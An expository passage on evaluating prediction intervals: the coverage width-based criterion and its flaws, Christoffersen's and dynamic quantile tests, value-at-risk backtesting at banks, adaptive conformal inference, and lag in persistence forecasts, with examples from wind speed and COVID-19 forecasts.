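Engineers who forecast wind power have often used a different combination of coverage and width, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) of Abbas Khosravi and co-authors. If $\bar w$ is the average width, $c$ the empirical coverage and $\eta$ a positive number that the evaluator chooses, then

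$$\mathrm{CWC} = \bar w\,\Big(1+\mathbf{1}\{c<1-\alpha\}\,e^{\eta\,(1-\alpha-c)}\Big).$$

One index combines coverage with interval width, and lower values are supposed to be better. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* explains that the index is meant to correct the main weakness of coverage, which is that a forecaster can raise it at will by widening the intervals. If coverage reaches the nominal level, the index is just the average width, usually as a fraction of the range of the outcomes. If coverage falls short, the index multiplies that width by a factor that grows exponentially with the shortfall.

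The index multiplies interval width by a penalty factor, which jumps from 1 to just over 2 as soon as coverage drops below the nominal level. With 1,000 independent cases, chance alone commonly moves the coverage of calibrated 90% intervals by a percentage point, so a good forecaster's index can double by luck. A worse problem is that a forecaster who always gives a single value instead of an interval has zero width and therefore scores zero, the best possible result, however large the penalty factor.

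Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, showed that the CWC can also favour useless intervals with perfect coverage. In their example, the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and is most likely to be near one of the ends. The true central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, so its CWC is 0.966. Suppose a forecaster instead issues the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten, and the single value 0.5 otherwise. These random intervals also have 90% coverage, but their CWC is 0.9, which is lower and therefore better. The interval score ranks the two the other way, with an expected value of about 0.98 for the true interval and 1.65 for the random ones.

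Pinson and Tastu concluded that the index could not support Khosravi and Nahavandi's comparisons of wind-power forecasts. Khosravi and Nahavandi replied with *Closure to the Discussion* (2014), a short note on how the index had affected their published intervals and on other ways to evaluate them. Others tried to repair the index. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) describes a case in which the original index gives a better score to the much wider of two sets of intervals with similar coverage, and proposes a new formula. Since the interval score dates from 1972 and is proper, it is hard to see what a repaired index would add.

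### When coverage comes first

Some users would object to any single score because they care about width only once intervals have the stated coverage. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) takes this approach to confidence intervals for a mean. Widening can make any interval valid, so the useful question is how wide a valid interval has to be. The paper separates methods that keep 95% coverage under every distribution tested from methods that do not. The latter give intervals that are 5% to 30% shorter, but this doesn't count in their favour, because their coverage falls far below 95% for some distributions. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* similarly counts prediction intervals as valid only if their coverage is at least nominal, and treats sharpness as a separate criterion.

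The interval score can be better for a model with worse coverage. When Ebola cases were declining, the Richards model had the best (lowest) interval score, 115.1, but its 95% intervals covered only 55.6% of outcomes. The double logistic model scored 118.5 and covered 80.6%. Neither model's coverage was close to 95%, but an official who needed the interval to contain the true number would have had good reason to prefer the double logistic model.

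Whether the score is appropriate depends on how the harm from a miss grows with its size. Azizi and colleagues give the example of a flood barrier built to an upper limit, where a large overflow does much more damage than a small one. A penalty proportional to the size of the miss makes sense in that case, but less sense for someone who pays the same fine for any miss.

Methods that meet a coverage requirement can be compared on measures other than average width. Azizi and colleagues scale each candidate set of intervals to the target coverage on held-out data, then choose the one with the lowest quantile loss. A user who prefers to compare widths can instead require correct coverage in each important group, which would rule out the single value 127 in their example. Either way, the coverage requirement needs some tolerance for sampling error, or a method with 89.8% observed coverage will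 be rejected in favor of a much wider one with 90.1%.

### Ranking intervals when the quantiles are unknown

Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, consider the harder problem of choosing between two long series of 90% intervals without knowing which quantiles the limits represent. They might be the 5% and 95% quantiles, or the 2% and 92%.

If both series have correct coverage and their misses are independent, the usual advice is to choose the shorter. Askanazi and colleagues derive this advice from a game in which an adversary sets the penalty for insufficient coverage. The penalty is infinite if coverage falls short and zero if it is too high, so the forecaster's best choice is the shortest interval with exactly the right coverage. This is a poor way to compare real forecasts, because series with 89% and 20% coverage would both have infinite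 losses and the researcher could not rank them.

A finite penalty for missing coverage must be large enough to keep the forecaster from giving up coverage for a narrower interval. Suppose the penalty for one percentage point of missing coverage equals the penalty for 1% of extra width. With normal outcomes, reducing the coverage of a 95% interval to 94% makes it about 4% narrower, so the forecaster gains by undercovering. The penalty needed depends on the distribution of the outcome, which the researcher does not know.

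A related difficulty is Casella's paradox. Suppose the loss is 0.2 for each gigawatt of width, minus 1 if the outcome falls inside the interval. If the outcome is normal with a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt, the correct 90% interval has an expected loss of −0.24, which is better than the zero loss of an interval with no width. If the standard deviation is 2 gigawatts, the correct interval has an expected loss of 0.42, so the forecaster does better by issuing a single value. Under this loss, the incentive to understate uncertainty grows as the outcome becomes more uncertain.

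The interval score avoids the paradox but assumes that the limits are particular quantiles. Askanazi and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a 75% interval for a skewed outcome between 0 and 1 whose density is highest at zero. The shortest interval with correct coverage starts at zero, is 0.13 wide and has an expected interval score of 0.29. An interval 0.19 wide with only 70% coverage gets a better score, 0.26, because its limits are closer to the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles. A forecaster asked for the shortest interval with correct coverage would therefore score worse by providing it than by reporting a wider, less well calibrated one.

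They call the general problem "perhaps unsolvable" and suggest that forecasters issue full distributions, for which proper scores exist. Central intervals are less of a problem because the forecaster has said which quantiles the limits are, and the interval score is designed to evaluate those quantiles. When the outcome's distribution is symmetric and single-peaked, like the normal, the central interval is also the shortest, so the conflict disappears. A forecaster who wants to issue the shortest interval for a skewed outcome can state the quantile level of each limit, and the evaluator can apply the pinball loss at those levels.

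## Misses that come in runs

The coverage of a set of intervals and their average interval score don't depend on the order of the cases, so neither can show whether the misses are scattered or clustered. A grid operator with enough reserve power for one bad day would find three misses in a row much worse than three in different months.

Suppose the operator's 90% intervals miss 5.6% of the time (one day in eighteen) after a hit and 50% of the time after a miss. In the long run, the share of misses $m$ must satisfy

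$$m = \frac{1-m}{18} + \frac{m}{2},$$

which gives $m = 1/10$. Coverage is exactly 90%, but the average run of misses lasts two days, against 1.1 if the days were independent. The chance that three given consecutive days are all misses is 2.5% instead of 0.1%. On the morning after a miss, the operator's "90%" interval is as likely to fail as to succeed, and the operator already has the information needed to correct it.

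Runs of misses can occur because the intervals are too narrow during a volatile period or because the centre of the forecast lags behind the outcomes. The tests below are meant for one-step-ahead forecasts and need adjusting when forecast horizons overlap, as when a forecast for two weeks ahead is issued every day.

### Christoffersen's tests

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, complained that most researchers implicitly assumed errors of constant variance, even when this was clearly false, and tested only average coverage. Let $I_t$ be 1 if case $t$ is a miss and 0 if it is a hit, and let $\alpha$ be the stated miss rate. Christoffersen's requirement is that

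$$P(I_t = 1 \mid \text{everything known before case } t) = \alpha \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Misses should then occur independently, with probability $\alpha$. An evaluator can test separately whether the overall miss rate is $\alpha$ and whether the chance of a miss depends on the past.

Kupiec's test of the count deals with the overall rate. To test for dependence, Christoffersen treats the misses as a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss can depend on whether the case before was a miss but on nothing earlier. Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, sets out the formulas. Let $n_{01}$ be the number of times a miss follows a hit, $n_{11}$ the number of times a miss follows a miss, and $n_{00}$ and $n_{10}$ the corresponding numbers of hits. The estimated miss rates are

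$$\hat\pi_{01} = \frac{n_{01}}{n_{00}+n_{01}}, \qquad \hat\pi_{11} = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{10}+n_{11}}, \qquad \hat\pi = \frac{n_{01}+n_{11}}{n_{00}+n_{01}+n_{10}+n_{11}},$$

after a hit, after a miss and overall. The test statistic for independence is

$$LR_{\text{ind}} = 2\log\frac{(1-\hat\pi_{01})^{n_{00}}\,\hat\pi_{01}^{\,n_{01}}\,(1-\hat\pi_{11})^{n_{10}}\,\hat\pi_{11}^{\,n_{11}}}{(1-\hat\pi)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\,\hat\pi^{\,n_{01}+n_{11}}}.$$

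The fraction compares the probability of the observed sequence under two separate miss rates with its probability under a single rate. If the misses are independent and the sample is large, the statistic has the same chi-squared distribution as Kupiec's, so the cut-off at the 5% level is again 3.84. Provided both tests use the same cases (the first has no predecessor, so the evaluator drops it), the two statistics add up to a joint one:

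$$LR_{\text{cc}} = LR_{\text{uc}} + LR_{\text{ind}},$$

where $LR_{\text{uc}}$ is Kupiec's statistic. The joint statistic has two degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 5.99. Christoffersen calls this a test of conditional coverage, although the only circumstance it takes into account is whether the previous case was a miss.

In 1,000 cases that match the operator's long-run rates exactly, the counts are as follows.

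| | Followed by a hit | Followed by a miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 850 | 50 | 5.6% |
| After a miss | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Kupiec's statistic is zero because the overall miss rate is exactly 10%, but the independence statistic is 125. Even with 100 cases in the same proportions, it would be 12.5. The independence test, in turn, does not measure the overall miss rate, so it would pass a forecaster whose 90% intervals missed 40% of outcomes at random.

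Christoffersen (1998) applied the method to exchange-rate forecasting procedures that risk managers advocated at the time. In *Evaluating interval forecasts of high‐frequency financial data*, Clements and Taylor (2003) used intraday returns on FTSE 100 futures to show that the Markov test is inappropriate when variance rises and falls on a regular schedule.

The Markov test can fail to detect misses that follow a daily schedule. Suppose a trading day has two volatile periods followed by two calm ones, and a forecaster's constant intervals miss 20% of outcomes in volatile periods and none in calm ones. The overall miss rate is 10%. Two misses in a row can occur only when both periods are volatile, which is true of one in four pairs of neighbouring periods. The probability of two misses in a row is therefore 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1%. Independent misses would give the same figure, so the chance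 of a miss is 10% after either a hit or a miss. The test would have no power however many days the evaluator collected, even though the time of day predicts when the intervals are unreliable.

Clements and Taylor instead considered a regression-based test and a modified Markov test. They found that the choice of approach changed the conclusions about several models of the futures returns.

### Value-at-risk and historical simulation

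Most of these tests come from finance, where volatile spells are common and banks have to report their value-at-risk forecasts. If $r_t$ is a bank's profit on day $t$, with losses negative, its 99% value-at-risk should satisfy

$$P(r_t < -\mathrm{VaR}_t \mid \text{information from the day before}) = 1\%.$$

The forecast is one-sided because an unexpectedly large profit does not threaten the bank's solvency. By this definition, the probability of an exception, a loss larger than forecast, must be 1% each day given what the bank knows, but the supervisors' traffic-light zones depend only on the number of exceptions. A bank with four exceptions in a year is in the green zone even if all four fell in the same week.

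According to Gordy and McNeil, most large banks had by 2018 relied mainly on some form of historical simulation for nearly two decades. In the basic version, the bank calculates what its current portfolio would have gained or lost under the market movements of each of, say, the last 500 days. The value-at-risk is then roughly the fifth-largest loss. The method does not require normal returns, but it treats every day in the window as equally likely to recur. Engle and Manganelli (1999) point out in *CAViaR* that it gives a return no chance of recurring once it leaves the window, so with a one-year window, value-at-risk can drop sharply a year after a very bad day.

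The method also responds late when volatility rises. Each day, one return enters the window and one leaves. The 1% quantile can move further into the losses only if the new return lies beyond it, so value-at-risk can rise only after a miss. If the forecasts have correct coverage, misses occur on one day in a hundred. Actual volatility rises much more often. In GARCH, a standard model in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and the square of yesterday's surprise, volatility that starts at its long-run level rises after any surprise larger than one standard deviation, which happens on about 32% of days if returns are normal.

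Surprises in either direction raise volatility in such a model, but a large profit leaves the loss quantile unchanged. Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, likewise found that historical simulation responds too little to changes in risk, and that large losses are what raise the measured risk.

The table shows what happens to a 99% value-at-risk when volatility suddenly triples and stays at that level. It assumes normal returns with mean zero and a 500-day window in which returns occur at their expected rates. The unit is the standard deviation of returns before the change.

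| Days since volatility tripled | Value-at-risk | Chance of a miss the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 22% |
| 20 | 2.75 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.15 | 8% |
| 250 | 6.16 | 2% |
| 500 | 6.98 | 1% |

In the first 60 days, the bank can expect about nine misses instead of 0.6. If the crisis then ends, its returns stay in the window for another 440 days and keep value-at-risk so high that misses almost never occur. If such a 60-day crisis comes once every 1,000 days, the bank has about 14 misses per cycle instead of the ten it should have. Kupiec's test would not reject 14 misses in 1,000 days (the statistic is 1.4), even though nine of them fall within three months.

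More data would not necessarily help. *Pitfalls in Backtesting Historical Simulation VaR Models* proves that the test of average coverage is always inconsistent for historical simulation, meaning that its chance of rejecting the faulty forecasts does not approach 100% as the sample grows. In large samples, that chance can even be below the test's stated significance level, so the faulty forecasts fail less often than correct ones would. The proof also covers filtered historical simulation, which divides past returns by their estimated volatility to react faster.

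### What happened at the banks

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, obtained the daily profits and 99% value-at-risk forecasts of six large American banks. The data ran from January 1998 to March 2000, starting earlier for one bank, and included the turmoil after Russia's default in August 1998. Their figures for all the banks add up to the following totals.

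| Period | Forecasts | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 1998 | 385 | 14 | 3.6% |
| All other days | 3,255 | 2 | 0.06% |
| Whole sample | 3,640 | 16 | 0.44% |

The banks had fewer than half the misses their forecasts implied over the whole sample, but more than three times the implied number during the crisis. A supervisor who looked only at coverage over the whole sample would have called them cautious. Because the 14 misses share one crisis, they are not 14 independent pieces of evidence, although the correlations between different banks' daily profits were mostly below 0.2.

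One bank had almost perfect coverage, with six misses in 581 days against an expected 5.8, but five of the six fell in the three crisis months. Kupiec's coverage statistic is only 0.007, while the independence statistic, which tests for clustering, is 4.00, just above its cut-off. Their sum, the joint statistic, is 4.01, which is below its cut-off of 5.99. The bank therefore passes the joint test of coverage and clustering even though it fails the test for clustering alone, so an evaluator should report the two components as well as their sum.

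Another bank had only three misses in 569 days, all within a 63-day stretch during the crisis. Three misses falling at random would be that close together only about 3% of the time. The Markov test does not detect this cluster because no two of the misses were on consecutive days, and the independence statistic is just 0.03. Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2016) argue that tests based on the correlation between one day and the next often fail to detect bad models over cycles of calm booms and volatile busts.

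To remedy this, Pajhede checks whether there was a miss on any of the last $k$ days, instead of only the day before. The formulas stay the same. Natural choices for $k$ are 5, 10 or 20 trading days (a week, two weeks or a month). A larger $k$ can detect looser clusters but uses up more of the sample. Pajhede also found that the chi-squared cut-offs can give the wrong rate of false alarms, and recommends simulating the distribution of the statistic instead.

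Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' forecasts with those from a simple GARCH model fitted only to each bank's past profits, with no data on its positions. The simple model responded more strongly to the crisis, although the banks' models tracked thousands of market prices and should have done better. At four of the five banks that had misses, its value-at-risk rose 80% to 250% above the average for the preceding three months, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%. Over the whole sample, the simple model had 43 misses, or 1.2%, and its average value-at-risk was lower than the bank's own at five of the six banks.

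The GARCH forecasts also had runs of misses. Twenty of the 43 misses came in the same three months, and the independence test rejected the forecasts for two banks, the same number as for the banks' own models. About a quarter of the GARCH forecasts also used data from the period they were forecasting. The banks were slow partly because regulation required them to reflect volatility over at least a year.

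The same pattern returned in the financial crisis a decade later. Gordy and McNeil describe a study by O'Brien and Szerszen of five large American banks from 2001 to 2014. Tests of average coverage rejected all five banks' forecasts as too cautious before and after the crisis, and as not cautious enough during it. Four banks' forecasts also failed the independence test during the crisis.

Supervisors with more detailed forecasts do not have to wait for rare misses. Since 2013, American banks have had to report the forecast probability of each day's result, which amounts to its PIT value $p_t$. Gordy and McNeil examine $|2p_t - 1|$, which is 0 for an outcome at the forecast median and close to 1 for an extreme one in either direction. If a bank reacts late to volatility, values near 1 tend to follow one another, even though the PIT values themselves could look uncorrelated because large gains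 and large losses are mixed together.

### The infinite-or-empty forecaster

A forecaster can pass tests of both coverage and independence without trying to forecast. Barber and colleagues' useless method issues an infinite interval with probability 90% and an empty one otherwise. With a fresh random draw each day, the misses are independent and occur at a rate of exactly 10%. Kupiec's test and the Markov test would each reject this forecaster only as often as they reject a perfect one.

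Engle and Manganelli constructed the same example for a single quantile. The forecaster of a 5% quantile issues an enormous positive number on a random 5% of days and an enormous negative number on the rest. The outcome falls below the forecast 5% of the time, and these misses are independent, but anyone who has seen the forecast knows almost for certain whether it will miss. Engle and Manganelli regard this as an extreme case of measurement error, because any random noise in a quantile forecast changes the chance of a miss given that forecast.

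Their dynamic quantile test therefore takes the forecast into account. For each case, the evaluator calculates

$$\mathrm{Hit}_t = I_t - \alpha,$$

which is $1-\alpha$ for a miss and $-\alpha$ otherwise. (In this literature, confusingly, a "hit" is a miss.) If the forecasts are right, the expected value of $\mathrm{Hit}_t$ is zero given anything known beforehand. No such information should help predict it, including the forecast itself. The evaluator collects a constant, the current forecast and several past values of $\mathrm{Hit}_t$ in a matrix $X$, with one row per case, and regresses $\mathrm{Hit}$ on them. The test statistic is

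$$DQ = \frac{\mathrm{Hit}'X\,(X'X)^{-1}X'\,\mathrm{Hit}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

If the forecasts are correct and the sample is large, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as $X$ has columns. The constant detects a wrong miss rate, the past values detect runs of misses, and the forecast detects intervals that are randomly made infinite or empty. The evaluator can add other columns, such as an indicator for each year or a separate estimate of volatility. A column for the time of day would detect the forecaster who issues constant intervals even though mornings are more volatile.

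The same calculation works for an interval if the evaluator uses its width as the forecast. Suppose outcomes are standard normal and a forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between ±1.44 and ±1.96. These intervals miss 15% and 5% of outcomes, so average coverage is 90% and the misses are independent. In 1,000 cases at these rates, with a constant and the width as the only columns, the statistic is about 28, above the cut-off of 5.99. The infinite-or-empty forecaster's statistic is about 1,000 when an indicator for infinite intervals replaces the width. With 100 cases, the coin-tossing forecaster would have a statistic of about 2.8 and would usually pass.

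Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Pham (2012) later criticised the linear regression as unsuitable for an outcome that can take only two values, and replaced it with binary-outcome models such as logit. A linear model can also overlook a nonlinear relationship, for example if misses are too common when the forecast is either very low or very high. Horvath, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A consistent specification test for dynamic quantile models*, estimate the relationship without assuming its shape and test whether it is zero everywhere. None of these tests can detect a pattern in a variable that the evaluator did not include.

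### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of waiting for a test to reveal a wrong miss rate, a forecaster can correct it continuously. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple way to do this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. Split conformal prediction chooses a margin of error from past errors at a fixed level, such as 90%. Gibbs and Candès let the level move. If $\alpha_t$ is the miss rate the forecaster aims for in case $t$, the update is

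$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - I_t),$$

where the step size $\gamma$ is a positive number. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, each miss lowers the target by 0.045, which makes the next interval wider, and each hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the forecaster issues the whole number line, and if it rises above 1, an empty set.

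The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over $T$ cases,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The left side is the error in the miss rate. On the right, $\alpha_{T+1}$ cannot drift far away. Once it is below 0, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so the next update must raise it. Once it is above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it. It therefore always lies between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and

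$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and a step size of $\gamma = 0.05$, coverage must be within 1.9 percentage points of 90% after 1,000 cases, and within 0.2 points after 10,000. A smaller step of 0.005 guarantees only that coverage is within 18 points after 1,000 cases, though it is usually much closer. Larger steps hold coverage closer to its target but make the interval width fluctuate more.

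Nothing in the argument concerns the data or the model. Unlike split conformal prediction, the method does not need exchangeable cases, and the bound would hold even if an adversary chose each outcome after seeing the interval. It also holds for absurd forecasts. Suppose the grid operator's model always predicts a demand of exactly 1,000 gigawatts, with no margin of error, unless $\alpha_t$ is below 0. After a few misses, the forecasts settle into a cycle of nine infinite intervals followed by one impossible prediction. Coverage converges to 90%, as promised. The same rule would bring an excellent model to 90%, so long-run coverage near that level says nothing about which of the two the operator has. (The Markov test would notice the absurd one, because its misses are too regular. With 1,000 cases, none of the 100 misses follows another, and the independence statistic is about 22.)

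Engle and Manganelli had already tried a close relative of this rule. Their "adaptive" model raises the value-at-risk limit after each miss and lowers it very slightly otherwise, instead of adjusting the target miss rate. *CAViaR* (2004), the published version of their paper, tested a smoothed form of the rule on 500 days of returns for General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500. With a target miss rate of 1%, the rule missed on 1.8%, 1.6% and 1.2% of days. Three competing models, which also responded to the size of recent returns, had miss rates between 1.2% and 1.8%. But the dynamic quantile test rejected the adaptive rule for all three series at the 1% significance level and did not reject any of the competitors.

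The ranking was different for 5% limits. On the S&P 500, the test rejected all of the four models except the adaptive rule. Engle and Manganelli suspect that the others failed because of a sudden burst of volatility near the end of the sample. Simple feedback can evidently help when conditions change in a way that a more elaborate model does not account for.

Defenders of adaptive methods can fairly reply that the guarantee is meant to protect users, not to provide evidence about the model. A company that must keep its miss rate near 10% whatever happens has good reason to want that guarantee. Average interval scores can still distinguish a good model from a bad one among forecasters who all use the rule, because the scores penalize width and infinite intervals have infinite width.

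A more serious complaint is that long-run average coverage can be on target even when the intervals miss too often in one month, as long as they miss less often in a later one. Gibbs and Candès addressed this in later work by running several step sizes side by side and giving more weight to those with the lowest recent pinball loss. Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) developed a method that limits the excess loss over time windows of every length. These methods recover faster after a change, so a crisis should produce fewer misses before the intervals widen.

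Correct coverage over short windows is still a limited goal. In 50 independent cases, a perfect forecaster's 90% intervals miss five times on average, but anything from one to nine misses is unremarkable. A method that forced exactly five misses into every 50 cases would make the misses partly predictable, because after five early misses a user would know that the remaining intervals could not fail. The operator who repeats a cycle of nine infinite intervals and one impossible prediction has exactly 90% coverage in every ten-day window.

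## Why a forecast can enclose the outcomes and still lag at sudden changes

A persistence forecast is centred on the latest observed value, and its width comes from the sizes of past changes. Its coverage can be good, with nearly every outcome inside the intervals, even though the forecaster does not try to predict where the series is heading.

Suppose a hospital's weekly influenza admissions have never changed by more than 25 from one week to the next, and the forecaster always issues an interval of the latest count plus or minus 25. Last week the hospital admitted 40 influenza patients. A small epidemic follows over the next eight weeks.

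| Week | Median | Interval | Admissions | Inside? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15 to 65 | 42 | yes | +2 |
| 2 | 42 | 17 to 67 | 60 | yes | +18 |
| 3 | 60 | 35 to 85 | 82 | yes | +22 |
| 4 | 82 | 57 to 107 | 105 | yes | +23 |
| 5 | 105 | 80 to 130 | 103 | yes | −2 |
| 6 | 103 | 78 to 128 | 84 | yes | −19 |
| 7 | 84 | 59 to 109 | 62 | yes | −22 |
| 8 | 62 | 37 to 87 | 43 | yes | −19 |

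Every outcome is inside its interval. But admissions peak in week 4 and the forecast median peaks in week 5, and the median is about 20 too low during the rise and about 20 too high during the fall. This happens in four steps:

1. The series makes a few large changes.
2. The forecaster adds them to the record of past errors and widens the intervals to match.
3. The next large change is about as big as the earlier ones, so the outcome lands inside the interval, close to one end.
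4. The forecaster moves the centre to the new value. If the series keeps moving, the centre is behind again.

The errors in the table average only 0.4 because each error is the change since the week before, and these changes add up to the difference between the final count and the starting one, here 43 − 40. For any series that stays within bounds, the average error of a one-step persistence forecast shrinks towards zero over time, so measuring average bias cannot reveal the lag.

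In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) measured how much a past jump can widen intervals. They simulated series whose level jumps by ten standard deviations of the noise 70% of the way through the history, then had several methods forecast the next 12 values. Five classical methods, one of which amounts to persistence for these series, produced nominal 80% intervals that covered 97% to almost 100% of the outcomes. The intervals from TimesFM-3, a neural-network forecaster that Google released in August 2026, covered 83% to 89% and were about half as wide.

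A single jump can make a persistence band based on the standard deviation of past changes almost 80% wider. If the level is otherwise steady, ordinary changes have twice the variance of the noise. A jump of ten noise standard deviations among 23 changes adds 100/23, or about 4.3, times the noise variance. The band widens only after the jump, a delay that also occurs in banks' historical simulation.

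### Harmless and harmful lag

In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus an independent random step. If the steps are standard normal, the ideal forecast of the next value is persistence, with the latest value as the median and the latest value ±1.645 as the 90% interval. Every quantile of this forecast is correct whatever the earlier values were, but when plotted over time, the medians trace the same curve as the outcomes one step late.

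*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) plots successive forecasts and their intervals against the outcomes, and notes that such a plot can reveal systematic lag. However, the ideal forecast of a random walk appears to lag just as much. The lag is a fault only if the forecaster had information that would have justified moving the centre of the interval sooner.

Now suppose that the series has momentum. Each change $d_t$ is 0.8 times the previous change plus standard normal noise $\varepsilon_t$:

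$$d_t = 0.8\,d_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The changes have a variance of $1/(1-0.8^2)\approx 2.78$ and a standard deviation of 1.67. A persistence forecaster who sets the width from past changes will issue the latest value ±2.74 as the 90% interval, and it will contain 90% of outcomes. But after an upward change of 3, the next change is normal with mean 2.4 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the results for this and other recent changes.

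| Last change | Coverage of the 90% interval | Outcomes above the 95% quantile | Outcomes above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.3% | 50% |
| +1 | 97% | 3% | 79% |
| +2 | 87% | 13% | 95% |
| +3 | 63% | 37% | 99% |
| +4 | 32% | 68% | 99.9% |

After a change of +3, coverage is 63%, and outcomes exceed the upper quantile 37% of the time instead of 5%. Even after a change of +1, when coverage looks high, almost 80% of outcomes lie above the median. Downward changes have the mirror-image effect.

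The ideal forecaster centres the interval on the latest value plus 0.8 times the last change and extends it 1.645 on either side. These intervals cover 90% of outcomes after every kind of change and are 40% narrower than the persistence forecaster's. The expected interval score improves from 6.88 to 4.13.

Most of the checks discussed so far would miss the problem. If the persistence forecaster issues a full normal distribution with standard deviation 1.67, every quantile is right on average and the PIT values are uniform. Grouping the cases by forecast hardly helps, because after the series has run for a long time, its level carries almost no information about the latest change.

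The misses do come in runs. In this example, the forecast misses about half of the time after a miss and about 5.6% of the time after a hit, nearly the same rates as for the grid operator in the previous section. Christoffersen's independence test would therefore reject the forecasts, but it would not show that a late centre caused the runs. A forecaster who widened the interval after each miss would reduce the runs but leave the centre just as late.

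### When sudden changes are rare

Momentum makes many of the intervals somewhat wrong. A rarer kind of change can make a few of them useless. Suppose sudden changes make up 5% of cases and the intervals miss all of them. Overall coverage is still 90% if coverage $c$ in the other cases satisfies

$$0.95\,c = 0.90,$$

which gives $c = 94.7\%$. With normal errors, the forecaster only has to make the ordinary intervals 18% wider than the correct ±1.645 to achieve this. Coverage of 90% is thus compatible with no coverage at all in the cases that users may care about most. The compensation reaches its limit when sudden changes make up 10% of cases, because coverage in the others cannot exceed 100%.

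These figures do not by themselves show that the forecaster made a mistake. Suppose every day has a 5% chance of a large jump, equally likely to be up or down, and nobody can tell in advance which days will have one. The 5% of probability below the correct 5% quantile then consists of the 2.5% chance of a downward jump and 2.5% from the lowest ordinary outcomes. The same split applies above the 95% quantile, so the correct 90% interval misses every jump and contains 94.7% of the ordinary outcomes. Ebrahim and colleagues kept the jump out of their test period because no method could have forecast it.

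Missing a sudden change is a fault if the forecaster could have predicted it. For example, a wind farm's own recent measurements may not show a coming change that instruments further away have already recorded.

### Wind speed at Stateline

Gneiting and colleagues compared three ways to forecast wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre. Their persistence forecast adds each of the 19 most recent errors to the latest hourly wind speed and replaces any negative result with zero. The forecast distribution is these 19 values, all equally likely.

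This recipe gives approximately the right coverage by construction, for the same reason as split conformal prediction. The central 90% interval runs from the lowest of the 19 values to the highest, and if past errors are a fair guide to the next one, the outcome falls outside it about 10% of the time. The central 50% interval runs from the fifth value to the fifteenth.

The second method is the autoregressive model, whose forecasts were normal distributions. The third is a regime-switching method that also uses measurements from two nearby towers, at Goodnoe Hills and Kennewick. It identifies the current weather regime and uses a separate model for each regime, fitted to data from the previous 45 days. The table gives the results for the 5,136 forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, so it scores the whole distribution.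 Lower scores are better.

| | Persistence | Autoregressive | Regime-switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 50.9% | 55.6% | 51.2% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 89.2% | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Average width of 90% intervals (m/s) | 7.51 | 6.55 | 5.31 |
| CRPS (m/s) | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Mean absolute error (m/s) | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.34 |

An evaluator who looked only at the coverage of the 90% intervals would rank the regime-switching method last. If the cases were independent, Kupiec's statistic would be about 14 for that method, 3.6 for persistence and 0.9 for autoregression, against a cut-off of 3.84. But the regime-switching method's intervals were 29% narrower than those of the persistence forecast, and its absolute error was 17% lower. It also had a better CRPS than the autoregressive model in each of the seven months.

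The persistence forecast's PIT histogram looked uniform, but the order of its PIT values showed a fault. Two-hour forecasts issued every hour overlap by one hour, so even ideal forecasts can have PIT values that are correlated one hour apart, but not two. The persistence forecast's values were still correlated two hours apart. Gneiting and colleagues call this a lack of fit but find it hard to interpret. They do not split the results by recent changes in the wind, so it is unclear how much of the forecast's larger error came from lagging at sudden changes and how much from ignoring the towers at steadier times.

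### COVID-19 cases

Epidemics are a harder test because case numbers can rise for weeks. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, used a persistence forecast as its baseline. The baseline's median for each of the next four weeks was the latest weekly count, and the width of its intervals came from past changes in the counts.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million of the Hub's case forecasts, from 24 teams. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Coverage was also too low overall, so the average did not hide these failures. Only one team reached 90% at every level (national, state and county), and some team forecasts had coverage as low as 23%.

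Teams generally predicted too few cases when numbers were rising and too many when they were falling, as expected when the centre of a forecast lags. Lopez and colleagues also counted how often a forecast implied a clear increase, with its whole 50% interval above the latest count. Such forecasts were more common for weeks at the peak of a wave than for weeks of growth.

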